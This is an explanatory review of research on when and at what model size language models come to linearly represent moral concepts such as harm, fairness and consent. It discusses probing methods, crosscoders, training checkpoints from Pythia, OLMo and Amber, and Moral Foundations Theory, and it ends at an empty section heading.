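# At what model size and training stage language models represent moral concepts

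## What it means for a model to represent a moral concept

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train it in two stages. In pretraining, which is much the longer stage, they adjust the network's weights until it predicts the next token well across hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code. This produces a base model. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant using example answers (supervised fine-tuning), comparisons of better and worse answers (preference optimisation) and reinforcement learning.

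The pretraining objective has no labels for right and wrong, but researchers can still tell from a base model's internal states whether a sentence describes a betrayal or a greeting. Grammar and word meaning become readable in a partly regular order as a model trains and as models get larger. More recently, researchers have begun to ask whether moral concepts such as harm, fairness, loyalty and consent also appear at predictable points in training and model size.

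*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training reorganizes moral structure already present after pretraining rather than creating it. If that holds generally, developers who want models to act well but look only at post-training will miss the stage when moral concepts form.

### Model size and training time

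In this literature, "scale" can mean model size or training time. Model size is the number of parameters, the adjustable weights in the network. Researchers measure training time in steps or tokens. In each step, the training program runs a batch of text through the model, measures the prediction error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The token count is the number of steps times the number of tokens in each batch. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Each checkpoint is a working model, so a researcher can run the same test on the network as it stood at step 1,000 and at step 100,000.

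Larger models are usually trained on more data as well. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI in which the 7-billion-parameter version trained on 4.05 trillion tokens, the 13-billion version on 5.6 trillion and the 32-billion version on 6.6 trillion. If the largest model represents fairness better than the smallest, the cause could be the extra parameters or the extra 2.5 trillion tokens. Comparing the models at the same training step doesn't equalize the data either, because the two larger models process twice as much text per step as the smallest. At step 10,000, the 7-billion model has processed about 42 billion tokens and the 13-billion model about 84 billion. Training compute, roughly six times parameters times tokens, combines model size and data in one number, so it can't be used to separate their effects.

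Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built the *Pythia* suite of models to avoid this problem. Its eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on the same text in the same order, with about 2.1 million tokens per step and about 300 billion tokens in all. At any given step, every size has therefore seen the same text. The team saved 154 checkpoints per model: one before training, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps after that. The closely spaced early checkpoints are useful for studying anything a model learns fast. The sizes are still not perfectly matched, because larger models have lower learning rates and 300 billion tokens is more than 4,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model but only 25 for the largest.

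Three other open releases are relevant to this question. In *LLM360*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) released Amber, a single model with a long series of checkpoints and the data chunk that went into each. OLMo 2 includes data, code, training logs and thousands of checkpoints. Its successor, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), includes every intermediate checkpoint and the exact data mixes.

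| Suite | Parameters | Training tokens | Checkpoints | Separates size from data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 8 sizes, 70 million to 12 billion | about 300 billion each | 154 per model | largely |
| Amber | 6.7 billion | 1.26 trillion | 360 | one size only |
| OLMo 2 | 7, 13 and 32 billion | 4.05, 5.6 and 6.6 trillion | thousands | no |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | up to 5.9 trillion in pretraining, plus two shorter stages | all released | only in part |

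Pythia allows the clearest comparison across model sizes, but its training runs are short by current standards. Liu and colleagues wrote as early as 2023 that it no longer reflected common practice, such as training on trillions of tokens. The OLMo runs are much closer to modern training, but their sizes are harder to compare.

### Activations and linear probes

Inside the model, each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it:

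h(new) = h(old) + attention output + feed-forward output

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, that attention mostly carries information between token positions, while the feed-forward part transforms each position separately. The resulting vectors are the model's activations. They have 512 entries in the smallest Pythia model and 5,120 in the largest. Before the first layer, the vector for "betrayed" is the same in every sentence. It can reflect who betrayed whom only after attention has brought in information from other positions, so a test on the initial vectors can only find information about individual words.

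The standard test is a probing classifier, or probe. According to Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review, the approach goes back to work in 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. A linear probe is the simplest version. The researcher freezes the model, collects activations for labelled sentences, and fits a vector w and a number b so that this rule gets as many labels right as possible:

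predict "moral" when w·h + b > 0

Here w·h means: multiply each entry of the activation h by the matching entry of w, and add up the results.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a study of moral concepts across training checkpoints, pairs "She betrayed the woman" with "She greeted the woman". The sentences form a minimal pair because they differ only in the word that carries the property. "Moral" here means morally charged, so the betrayal sentence is labeled moral and the greeting sentence neutral. The model processes each sentence, and the researcher averages the vectors of all its tokens at a chosen layer to get one vector, h. Suppose, with invented numbers and only two entries per vector, that the betrayal gives h = (0.9, 0.2), the greeting gives h = (0.3, 0.4), and the fitted probe has w = (2, −1) and b = −0.8. The betrayal scores 1.8 −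 0.2 − 0.8 = 0.8, which is above zero, so the probe labels it moral. The greeting scores 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the probe labels it neutral.

Reblitz-Richardson used 240 such pairs, held some out of fitting, and scored the probe on those. Guessing would get half of them right. Repeating this at every layer and checkpoint gives a curve of accuracy against training time. The onset is the first checkpoint at which the curve passes a stated threshold. That study used a threshold of 70 per cent, averaged over layers. This figure is a convention, and a lower one would move each onset earlier or leave it unchanged.

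The fitted w is also a direction in activation space, and a step along it moves an activation vector from the neutral side toward the moral side. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions like this one. Barez and colleagues count the success of linear probes among the evidence for a weak version, in which some concepts are represented this way, but they list enough counterexamples that they call the hypothesis a useful approximation rather than a universal law. If a model first encodes a concept in a curved or scattered form, a linear probe will miss it until later. An onset therefore marks when a concept becomes linearly readable, which may be after the model first represents it.

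### Four claims that go by one name

A statement that a model "represents" harm or fairness can mean at least four things, and the literature often slides between them.

In the weakest sense, a model represents a moral concept if the concept can be decoded from the model's internal representations. A probe shows this when it beats both chance and suitable controls on sentences held back from fitting. Controls are needed because a classifier given only which words occur can also distinguish "betrayed" from "greeted". Decodable information may be a mere by-product. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which a probe could learn to predict a linguistic property from a model's representations even though the property was of no use for the task the model was trained on.

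A stronger claim is that the model encodes the concept in context, so that the representation depends on how the words combine. Testing this requires sentences in which no single word determines the moral label. In one pair from Reblitz-Richardson, a man gives his last loaf of bread to a stranger, who is hungry in one version and wealthy in the other. Neither adjective is a moral word. Some other pairs in the set contrast words that are morally loaded on their own, such as "protect" and "humiliate", and even with neutral words a probe could memorise which ones go with which label. A better test is to train the probe on some kinds of sentence and evaluate it on another kind that shares almost none of the contrasting words, because a probe that had only memorised words would fail there.

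Neither result shows that the model uses the concept. For that, someone has to intervene on the activations and see whether the output changes. One method deletes the probe's direction from each activation:

h(edited) = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

After this edit, w·h is zero, so the probe can no longer detect the concept. If the model's output changes, the information along that direction was contributing to it. If the output stays the same, the conclusion is weaker because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Other methods copy the relevant part of an activation from one sentence into another, or add the direction to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering.

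*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows how much the features a probe relies on can differ from those that affect a model's behaviour, though it studied truthfulness rather than morality. It broke a true/false probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model, into small component features and ranked them by how much the probe relied on them, then by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12 per cent. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27 per cent of the model's outputs. Removing the same number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing a random set flipped 1 per cent. The method is not specific to truth, so moral probes deserve the same suspicion until someone tests whether changing the features they rely on changes the model's behaviour.

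The fourth claim is that the model's answers express the concept, and the evidence for it is behavioural. A researcher gives the model a phrase such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" and compares the probabilities of "justified" and "wrong" as the next word. Users see the model's answers, but these are an uncertain guide to what it represents internally. A small base model may encode a distinction and still handle the question format badly. The wording of the prompt can also account for much of the result. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) reports that most of the internal features it found separating moral from neutral prompts respond to the word "morally" at the end.

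The same study has the best example so far of a moral concept for which some of these claims hold and another mostly doesn't. Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases describing a better and a worse version of some conduct, and had five annotators rate whether the difference was moral or a matter of prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or evidence. They ran the pairs through 14 models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. The category can be decoded from the activations, and it also shows in the models' answers. Given a few examples and asked what a phrase "is a matter of", the models ranked the annotators' category first 81 to 92 per cent of the time. Yet the category contributes little to the models' judgement of which version is better. When the team deleted the direction for the moral category in eight of the smaller models, or swapped it for another category's, the preference for the better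 version of a moral pair fell by just 2 to 11 per cent in seven of them. The judgement of a theft also depends on the same attention components as the judgement of a rude remark or a risky shortcut.

### Moral foundations and perceived harm

A test of when moral concepts appear also needs a list of them. Most studies take theirs from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph, Jesse Graham and others developed from 2004 onwards. The theory holds that human moral intuitions rest on several innate systems, which each culture shapes differently. It describes how people judge and makes no claim about what is right. The original five foundations, each paired with its violation, are care/harm, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion, and sanctity (or purity)/degradation. Later versions add liberty/oppression as a candidate.

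*The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* describes two groups of foundations. Care and fairness are "individualizing" because they generally concern the protection and fair treatment of individuals. Loyalty, authority and sanctity are "binding" because they tie people into larger groups and institutions. The labels are loose, since concern for welfare can also extend to a group. Support for the five-way structure is decent but not overwhelming. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) cites a Swedish study in which five factors fitted questionnaire answers better than two or three did, though the researchers did not consider the fit optimal.

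In the main rival theory, all the foundations share a single basis. Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, argue that people condemn an act to the extent that they perceive harm in it, together with a broken norm and negative feeling. They define harm as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient. Readers of their opening example, "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried", condemn the man without knowing what the made-up verb means. On this view, a conservative who objects to a breach of purity sees a victim where a liberal sees none, and the foundations are only labels for kinds of values, as genres are for kinds of music. Haidt and his colleagues reply that many experiments have found differences between violations of sanctity and harmful acts.

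The two theories suggest different patterns to look for in a model. If harm is the common core, a harm direction might appear first and the other concepts might depend on it. If the foundations are separate, they might emerge separately and at different times. But both theories are about human minds, and a network that learns from human writing could reproduce either pattern simply because the text contains it.

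Most research on language models uses the foundations to sort examples. Reblitz-Richardson states that the six categories, with 40 pairs each, are there to give balanced coverage and imply nothing about how models organise morality. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports that all five original foundations have separable directions in all seven base models tested, but this result calls for the same caution. The threshold for "separable" was low, a classification score (the area under the curve) above 0.55 where chance is 0.5, and a probe would presumably find directions for musical genres as well. Consent has no foundation of its own, so a dataset built on the foundations has no category for it. Evidence on consent has to come from work with other lists, such as the pairs of Liga and colleagues, which cover honesty, property and consent alongside harm, fairness and loyalty.

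## When grammatical and semantic features appear in training

Finding that a model starts to represent fairness at step 5,000 would mean little unless we also knew when it starts to represent other features. Grammar and word meaning are the best comparison because researchers have tracked them through training since 2019 and have found that they appear in much the same order in several kinds of model.

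### The early record

The first detailed studies used small models of an older type, which fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. *Probing Across Time* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) retrained one of these, RoBERTa, for a million steps and tested about 62 checkpoints. Some tests were linear probes for properties such as part of speech. Others needed no classifier and checked, for example, whether the model scored "These casseroles disgust Kayla" above the same sentence with "disgusts".

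On the linguistic probes, RoBERTa made 97 per cent of its improvement within the first 20 per cent of training. Most of the tests of facts and common sense needed more than half of training to reach 97 per cent of their best score. Many reasoning tests hardly improved at all, and the model did no better than guessing when comparing the sizes of two objects. Current models answer such questions easily, so that last result is specific to a small model with a short training run. Retraining RoBERTa on other domains and amounts of text changed its learning speed and final scores, but it still generally learned grammar before facts.

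In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at the beginning of training. They studied MultiBERTs, a set of models that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The earliest public checkpoint was at step 20,000, when the models had already learned most of what many of the probes could find. They therefore trained their own models for the early steps, saved 29 more checkpoints for each of five seeds, and probed for nine properties. Probe scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 in a run of 2 million steps, but the properties settled at different times.

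| Property | When the probe's score settles |
|---|---|
| Part of speech; topic of the text | within about 10,000 steps |
| Syntactic dependencies (which word is the subject of which verb, and so on); coreference (which words refer to the same thing) | about 100,000 steps |
| Named entities | still rising after 100,000 steps |
| Sentiment; whether one sentence follows from another | early rise, then a second small gain after 100,000 steps |
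| Question answering | mostly near the guessing rate |

Sentiment is the feature in this table most similar to moral content, and researchers have since measured when probes can detect grammar, sentiment and moral content during the training of OLMo-2 1B. The late gains in the other rows came mostly from open-ended categories. Performance on pronouns and determiners levelled off early, while performance on names of people and organisations kept improving as the model was trained on more of them. Moral vocabulary is also open-ended, so slow improvement after an early jump would be unsurprising.

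An onset read off this study's curves has to be judged against the untrained network, where probes already scored above 60 per cent on part of speech and coreference, probably because a probe can memorise a label for each word's random but fixed starting vector. Training steps are also even less comparable here than between the OLMo 2 sizes, because 10,000 steps cover about 133 million tokens in MultiBERTs and about 21 billion in Pythia.

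### Following single features with crosscoders

A probe can find only the property that the researcher has labelled. A crosscoder works the other way round: it breaks the activations into thousands of features and lets the researcher see afterwards when each one formed. It fits one dictionary of features to several checkpoints at once, in these steps:

1. The researcher picks checkpoints from one training run, feeds the same text to all of them, and records the activations x(c) of one layer at each checkpoint c.
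2. An encoder combines the activations for a token from all checkpoints into a single list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(Σ W_enc(c) x(c) + b), where the sum runs over checkpoints and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Because there is only one list, feature 500 is the same feature at every checkpoint.
3. Each checkpoint has its own decoder, which rebuilds that checkpoint's activation from the shared list: x̂(c) = W_dec(c) f + b(c).
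4. The fitting procedure adjusts the encoders and decoders to make the rebuilding error small, while paying a penalty of f_i × ‖W_dec,i(c)‖ for each feature i at each checkpoint. The penalty leaves only a few features active on any one token. It also shrinks a feature's decoder vector towards zero at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help.
5. The length of a feature's decoder vector at each checkpoint then gives its history.

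In a made-up example, a feature's decoder vector has length 0.02 at step 0, 0.05 at step 512, 0.9 at step 2,000 and 1.0 at the end, so the feature formed between steps 512 and 2,000. Separate dictionaries for each checkpoint would not let a researcher track the feature this way, because nothing would link feature 500 in one dictionary to any feature in another. The researcher then reads the passages on which the feature is most active to find out what it represents.

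Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted crosscoders to 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features exist before training, in the randomly initialized network, and then fade. Most of the others begin to form at about step 1,000, after about 2.1 billion tokens. Until then, the model mainly learns how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which. Most features also change direction around step 1,000, ending up almost at right angles to their earlier directions. A probe fitted at step 500 would therefore probably fail at step 2,000, even if both checkpoints represent the property it was trained to detect.

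More complex features tend to appear later. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, features that respond to the preceding token appear at around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which respond when the first token of an earlier pair recurs and help predict the second, appear mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as do features that depend on wider context. The tendency is weaker than these examples suggest. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 random features, and the ratings had a correlation of only 0.31 with the time of peak strength, which means they account for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

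Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used the same method to study subject-verb agreement. In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from about 50 per cent, the guessing rate, to over 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens (roughly steps 60 to 2,000). It rose first on irregular plurals and later on sentences with a distracting clause between subject and verb. They then estimated, for each feature, how much the model's preference for the correct verb would weaken if that feature were set to zero.

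At 1 billion tokens, the features that mattered included a detector for the word fragment "-ans" and one for the noun "woman". By 4 billion there was a feature for plural nouns that denote people, such as "students" and "bloggers", and by 286 billion there was one for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions". Accuracy barely changed between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but the features behind it kept shifting from particular words towards grammatical classes. In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, features shared across languages partly replaced detectors for single languages. Human annotators named these features, so the labels depend partly on judgement, and the effect estimates are gradient-based approximations. Still, this is a clear precedent for accuracy staying flat while a model moves from word detectors to more abstract features, which is the change that matters most for moral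 concepts.

Crosscoder timings also depend on which checkpoints are used. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applied a crosscoder to the matrix that Pythia-1B uses to turn its final activations into token scores. When the checkpoints included the very start of training, 24.1 per cent of features peaked early and then decayed, compared with 0.02 per cent when the checkpoints began at step 256.

Probe curves have a different weakness. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* that researchers have assumed, without independent confirmation, that a rise in probe accuracy tracks the learning itself. To see where the training signal concentrates, they took the gradient of the prediction error with respect to the activations at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, and measured how much of it lay along the directions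 that a probe for a given concept uses. They compared this share with the share for random directions, then subtracted the same measure for a probe trained on arbitrary labels.

For 12 lexical, grammatical and semantic concepts, the measure first peaked before the steepest rise in probe accuracy in 11 cases in the smaller model and 9 in the larger, so an onset can come after learning has started. Some concepts had a second peak much later. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) separately tests when the model starts to use the information, and finds that the timing differs between models. The test keeps only a few components of the activations and checks whether the model's output is preserved.

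### What sets the order

The simplest candidate is frequency in the training text. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested it on facts, such as which instrument a musician plays or which city is a country's capital. For each such relation they tried to replace the model's computation with a single linear map:

o ≈ W s + b

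In this map, s is a middle-layer activation for the subject ("Miles Davis"), and o is the final activation from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"). The study then used the map to edit s so that the model would name another musician's instrument, and counted how often this worked. It classed a relation as almost perfectly linear if more than 90 per cent of the edits worked.

The success of the edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object appeared together in the training sequences, and less strongly with the frequency of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) alone. Relations became reliably linear once their pairs had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J (a 6-billion-parameter model) and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, whose checkpoints the team could test, it made no difference whether a relation passed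 the threshold early or late in training. The larger models apparently need fewer examples, but Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to settle the effect of size, and GPT-J was also trained on different data.

In one exception, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84 per cent of the time, but the edits worked in only 44 per cent of cases. Stars and their constellations had appeared together in the training data about 21 times on average. A model can evidently answer questions about something rare without representing it along a simple linear map, so a linear probe could miss a rare moral concept that the model handles well. The study also covered only facts, where one word maps to another. It is an open question whether "taken without asking" and "wrong" behave like "France" and "Paris".

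Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a more general theory. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, each either learned or not, and that unit k helps with a fraction p(k) of predictions. If the model needs τ relevant examples to learn a unit, it learns unit k once the number of examples D satisfies

D × p(k) = τ, so D = τ / p(k)

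A unit that is ten times rarer takes ten times as much data to learn. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks of unequal frequency, and the networks learned them roughly from most to least frequent. Each subtask went from unsolved to solved quite abruptly, while the average error fell smoothly. In the Pythia language models, predictions of most tokens improve gradually with model size, which Michaud and colleagues attribute to many units contributing to each prediction. They acknowledge that a process with no discrete units might be the simpler explanation.

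Applied to three moral words, the rule gives definite predictions. The frequencies below are invented for illustration, as is the threshold of 10,000 uses.

| Word | Assumed uses per million tokens | Tokens needed for 10,000 uses | Step in a Pythia run |
|---|---|---|---|
| hurt | 50 | 200 million | about 95 |
| unfair | 5 | 2 billion | about 950 |
| consent | 2 | 5 billion | about 2,400 |

The predicted order is "hurt", "unfair", "consent". A different threshold would move all three onsets by the same factor and leave the order alone.

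It is hard to decide which uses of a word to count. Much of the time, "consent" appears on the web in cookie notices and legal forms. If only a tenth of its uses concern permission between people, the relevant frequency falls to 0.2 per million, and the onset moves to 50 billion tokens, or about step 24,000. "Hurt" has the same problem, since it also describes falling sales and injured knees. The result from Merullo and colleagues suggests counting how often "consent" occurs near the acts it permits or forbids, instead of counting single words.

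The gaps between onsets are less certain than their order. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) argues that learning time is proportional to 1/p only under plain gradient descent, where the strength of the training signal is proportional to the frequency p. Language models usually train with optimisers that rescale that signal. In the paper's alternative, the Domino model, a network learns skills one after another, in time proportional to their number. It would then learn the three words at roughly even intervals, rather than at times in the ratio 1 : 10 : 25.

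Ordering skills by frequency also ignores that some skills depend on others, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews several later accounts of learning order that give prerequisites a larger role. Suppose that a model can represent "unfair" only after it can compare how two people fare, and that it takes 6 billion tokens to learn this comparison. The model then can't represent "unfair" before 6 billion tokens, and it learns "unfair" after "consent" even though "unfair" is more common.

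Some evidence suggests that prerequisites matter. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models 91 simple tasks, 38 of which chain simpler ones together, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the chained task emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases it emerged before one of them, and in 3 before both. Components therefore tend to emerge first, but with many exceptions, at least as measured by the models' answers.

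### How stable the order is

An order found in one training run could be due to chance. To check, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), a team that includes several of Pythia's developers, trained 45 more models for *PolyPythias*, giving ten runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. They found that probes for seven linguistic properties began to improve at about step 1,000 at every size, improved quickly until about step 10,000 and then mostly levelled off, except in the smallest models. The curves correlated at 0.99 between sizes. Only two of the 50 runs went clearly wrong, both at 410 million parameters.

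The 0.99 correlation pools all properties and checkpoints, so any set of curves that start low, rise and flatten will correlate strongly, even if two properties with similar onsets swap places. It is much better evidence that linguistic properties are learned in a common window than that they are learned in a particular order within it. Models that differed only in seed also agreed only moderately on multiple-choice questions (0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). In MultiBERTs, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that the directions for the same property in two seeds were more than 80 degrees apart. A harm direction from one run would therefore be useless in another, even if harm emerged at the same step in both.

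The evidence across model families comes from Liu and colleagues, who ranked 91 tasks by the checkpoint at which a model first reached 80 per cent accuracy. They used models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters from the Pythia, OLMo-2, OLMo 3 and LLM360 families. The models' rankings correlated at 0.81 on average, and at 0.64 for the least similar pair. Agreement dropped sharply when they defined emergence as reaching a fraction of each model's best score, which a weak model can do while still performing badly at the task. Their checkpoints were also about 20 billion tokens apart. That interval would span all of Pythia's first 10,000 steps, when scores on most of the linguistic probes rise.

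### Predictions for moral concepts

If moral concepts follow the same pattern as grammar and word meaning, checkpoint studies should find the following:

- Probes that can rely on single loaded words should succeed early, no later than the main window for linguistic features (Pythia steps 1,000 to 10,000, or about 2 to 21 billion tokens). Compositional moral encoding, which depends on who did what to whom, should come later, and not before the model represents subjects and objects.
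- Concepts that the training text uses often should come first. That probably puts harm ahead of fairness, with the place of consent depending on how one counts it. A corpus with different frequencies should change the order. If two concepts differ tenfold in relevant frequency and still appear together, frequency alone is the wrong explanation.
- On the same data, larger models should reach each onset at an earlier step, because they need fewer examples, and the order should stay roughly the same.
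- The order should survive a change of seed. A gap between the onsets of harm and fairness counts for little if it is smaller than the spread of harm's own onset across seeds.
- The representation should keep changing after probe accuracy levels off. Tests that strip out the loaded words or move to new kinds of sentence should therefore go on improving when the ordinary accuracy curve has gone flat.

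## Tracking moral concepts through pretraining

In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) were the first to try to follow morally relevant properties through a whole pretraining run. They probed all 360 checkpoints of Amber, the 7-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project, for five properties they grouped as "trustworthiness". For each property, they took or adapted sentences from an existing test.

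| Property | Source of sentences | What the probe had to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | TruthfulQA, 817 questions | a question with a true answer; the same with a false one |
| Toxicity | ToxiGen, statements about 13 minority groups | toxic and benign statements |
| Privacy | ConfAIde, plus examples written by GPT-4 | text that violates someone's privacy and text that doesn't |
| Fairness | StereoSet | statements with and without a stereotype |
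| Robustness | SST-2, sentences from film reviews | original sentences and copies with random letters switched between upper and lower case |

The concept names are broader than what the labels cover. "Fairness" here covers only stereotypes about race, religion, profession and gender, not cheating or unequal shares. "Robustness" isn't a moral property, since the probe only has to detect odd capitalization.

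At each of Amber's 32 layers, the team trained a linear probe on the last-token activations of four fifths of the sentences and tested it on the remaining fifth. Accuracy rose early in pretraining, then fluctuated for the rest of the run, and was highest in the middle layers. Early checkpoints of the first OLMo model, also with 7 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

The Amber checkpoints are about 3.5 billion tokens apart, which is too far to show when learning begins. Linguistic probes on Pythia begin to improve at about 2.1 billion tokens, so the main learning window starts before Amber's first trained checkpoint. Qian and colleagues had this problem with a second measure, which estimated how strongly a layer's activations depend on the labels and on the first layer's activations, used as a stand-in for the input. In the public checkpoints, the dependence on the input seemed only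 to fall. Suspecting that they had missed the beginning, they retrained the model on the data for the first checkpoint and saved copies more often.

With the extra copies, they found two phases. In the first, which was much shorter, the activations came to depend more on both the input and the labels. In the second, they depended less and less on the input but increasingly on the labels. These dependences were estimated with a stand-in for mutual information, which is very hard to compute for vectors with thousands of entries. If this estimate is sound, the labelled properties kept becoming more prominent in the activations after probe accuracy had stopped improving.

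They also tested whether a direction from the middle of pretraining could change the behaviour of a finished assistant. They averaged the activations of positive and negative examples at checkpoint 179, took the difference v, and added it to the activations of AmberChat, the assistant made from Amber:

h(steered) = h + α v

The number α sets how strongly a vector is applied. AmberChat's combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 0.37 to 0.68 with a vector built from TruthfulQA, and to 0.66 with a vector taken from AmberChat itself. With a toxicity vector at α = 0.5, the share of toxic output fell by about half.

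So at least some directions that form by mid-pretraining still work after post-training. The experiment doesn't show that the checkpoint used them. The effects also weren't specific, because the truthfulness vector lowered AmberChat's score on recognising stereotypes from 0.54 to 0.50, which is chance.

### Four probes on OLMo-2 1B

The 2026 study that paired "She betrayed the woman" with "She greeted the woman" has more closely spaced checkpoints and a control for vocabulary. It fitted four kinds of linear probe to all 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B at 37 checkpoints, from step 0 to step 36,000. The sentiment and syntax examples below are invented to match the study's description of those datasets.

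| Probe | What differs within a pair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single moral words | one morally loaded word | "She betrayed the woman" / "She greeted the woman" |
| Sentiment | one positive or negative adjective | "The soup was delicious" / "The soup was awful" |
| Compositional moral | a motive, target, consequence or role | "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother" / the same with "humiliate" |
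| Syntax | whether the sentence is well formed | "The dog chased the cat" / "The dog the chased cat" |

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a later paper in the same series, explains where the 240 single-word pairs came from. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, generated 1,200 candidate pairs from hand-written examples. Automatic checks compared the sentences for length and similarity, and a language model judged whether the sentences meant to be neutral were neutral.

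The compositional set has 200 pairs, 50 for each of four constructions:

- **Motive:** the lie to protect or humiliate a brother.
- **Target:** the loaf of bread given to a hungry or a wealthy stranger.
- **Consequence:** a secret kept so that a sister stays "safe" or "hurt".
- **Role reversal:** a judge who accepts a gift to free an innocent or a guilty prisoner.

The author banned 47 strongly loaded words, such as "murder" and "torture", from every pair of sentences. The two sentences in each pair also had to share at least 60 per cent of their content words.

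The single-word moral probe separates morally charged sentences from neutral ones. In the compositional set, both sentences describe morally relevant conduct, and the probe separates the better version from the worse. A gap between the two probes' onsets could therefore come from this difference in task as well as from the need to combine words.

Probe accuracies in the next table are averages over all 16 layers, and the onset threshold is 70 per cent. The lexical floor in the last column is the accuracy of a classifier whose only input is which words occur.

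| Probe | Onset step | Tokens by then | Accuracy at onset | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Lexical floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single moral words | 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 76% | 96% | 86% |
| Sentiment | 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 79% | 98% | 80% |
| Compositional moral | 5,000 | 10.5 billion | 71% | 77% | 63% |
| Syntax | 6,000 | 12.6 billion | 72% | 77% | 59% |

The compositional row averages four random splits of the pairs into training and test sets, which had onsets at steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000. The other three rows come from one split each. The syntax onset, at step 6,000, falls within the compositional range, so these data don't show whether the syntax or the compositional onset came first. All four splits used the same trained model, so they show how much the result depends on the choice of sentences, but not whether a second training run would give the same onsets.

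### How early is step 1,000?

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made these checkpoints after training the original model, in a new run that started from the same initial weights but did not reproduce the original exactly. The model had processed 21 billion tokens by step 10,000 and 63 billion by step 30,000, according to Ai2's documentation for the checkpoints, *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*. That is about 2.1 million tokens per step, the same as in Pythia, so step numbers from the two are directly comparable. The last checkpoint, at step 36,000, comes after about 76 billion tokens.

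The study reports that the finished model was trained on about 2.2 trillion tokens, but Ai2's model card, *OLMo 2 0425 1B*, lists 4 trillion in the main stage and another 50 billion in a shorter second stage. By the model card's total, step 1,000 comes after 0.05 per cent of pretraining, step 5,000 comes after 0.26 per cent, and all 37 checkpoints together cover only 1.9 per cent. The study's figure would roughly double these percentages. Either way, when the study describes an accuracy curve as flat for the rest of training, that covers only the next 30,000 steps or so, and most of the model's training comes later.

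Both moral onsets fall between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the window in which linguistic probes on Pythia improve. But step 1,000 is the first checkpoint after the untrained network, so the single-word onset could have occurred anywhere in the first thousand steps. If word frequency determines the order in which moral words emerge, much of that sequence could also occur before step 1,000 and go unobserved. Pythia's checkpoints at steps 1 to 512 would be better for studying this period.

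The author describes the single-word and sentiment curves as step-like and the other two as gradual, and suggests that a model can pick up a loaded word from local word statistics all at once but takes longer to learn to combine words. The published accuracies fit this account only loosely, because the single-word probe's accuracy rises fast but over several checkpoints. It was 59 per cent on the untrained network, between 73 and 76 per cent at step 1,000, depending on the run of the probe, and 94 per cent at step 4,000.

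### Why the order of onsets proves little

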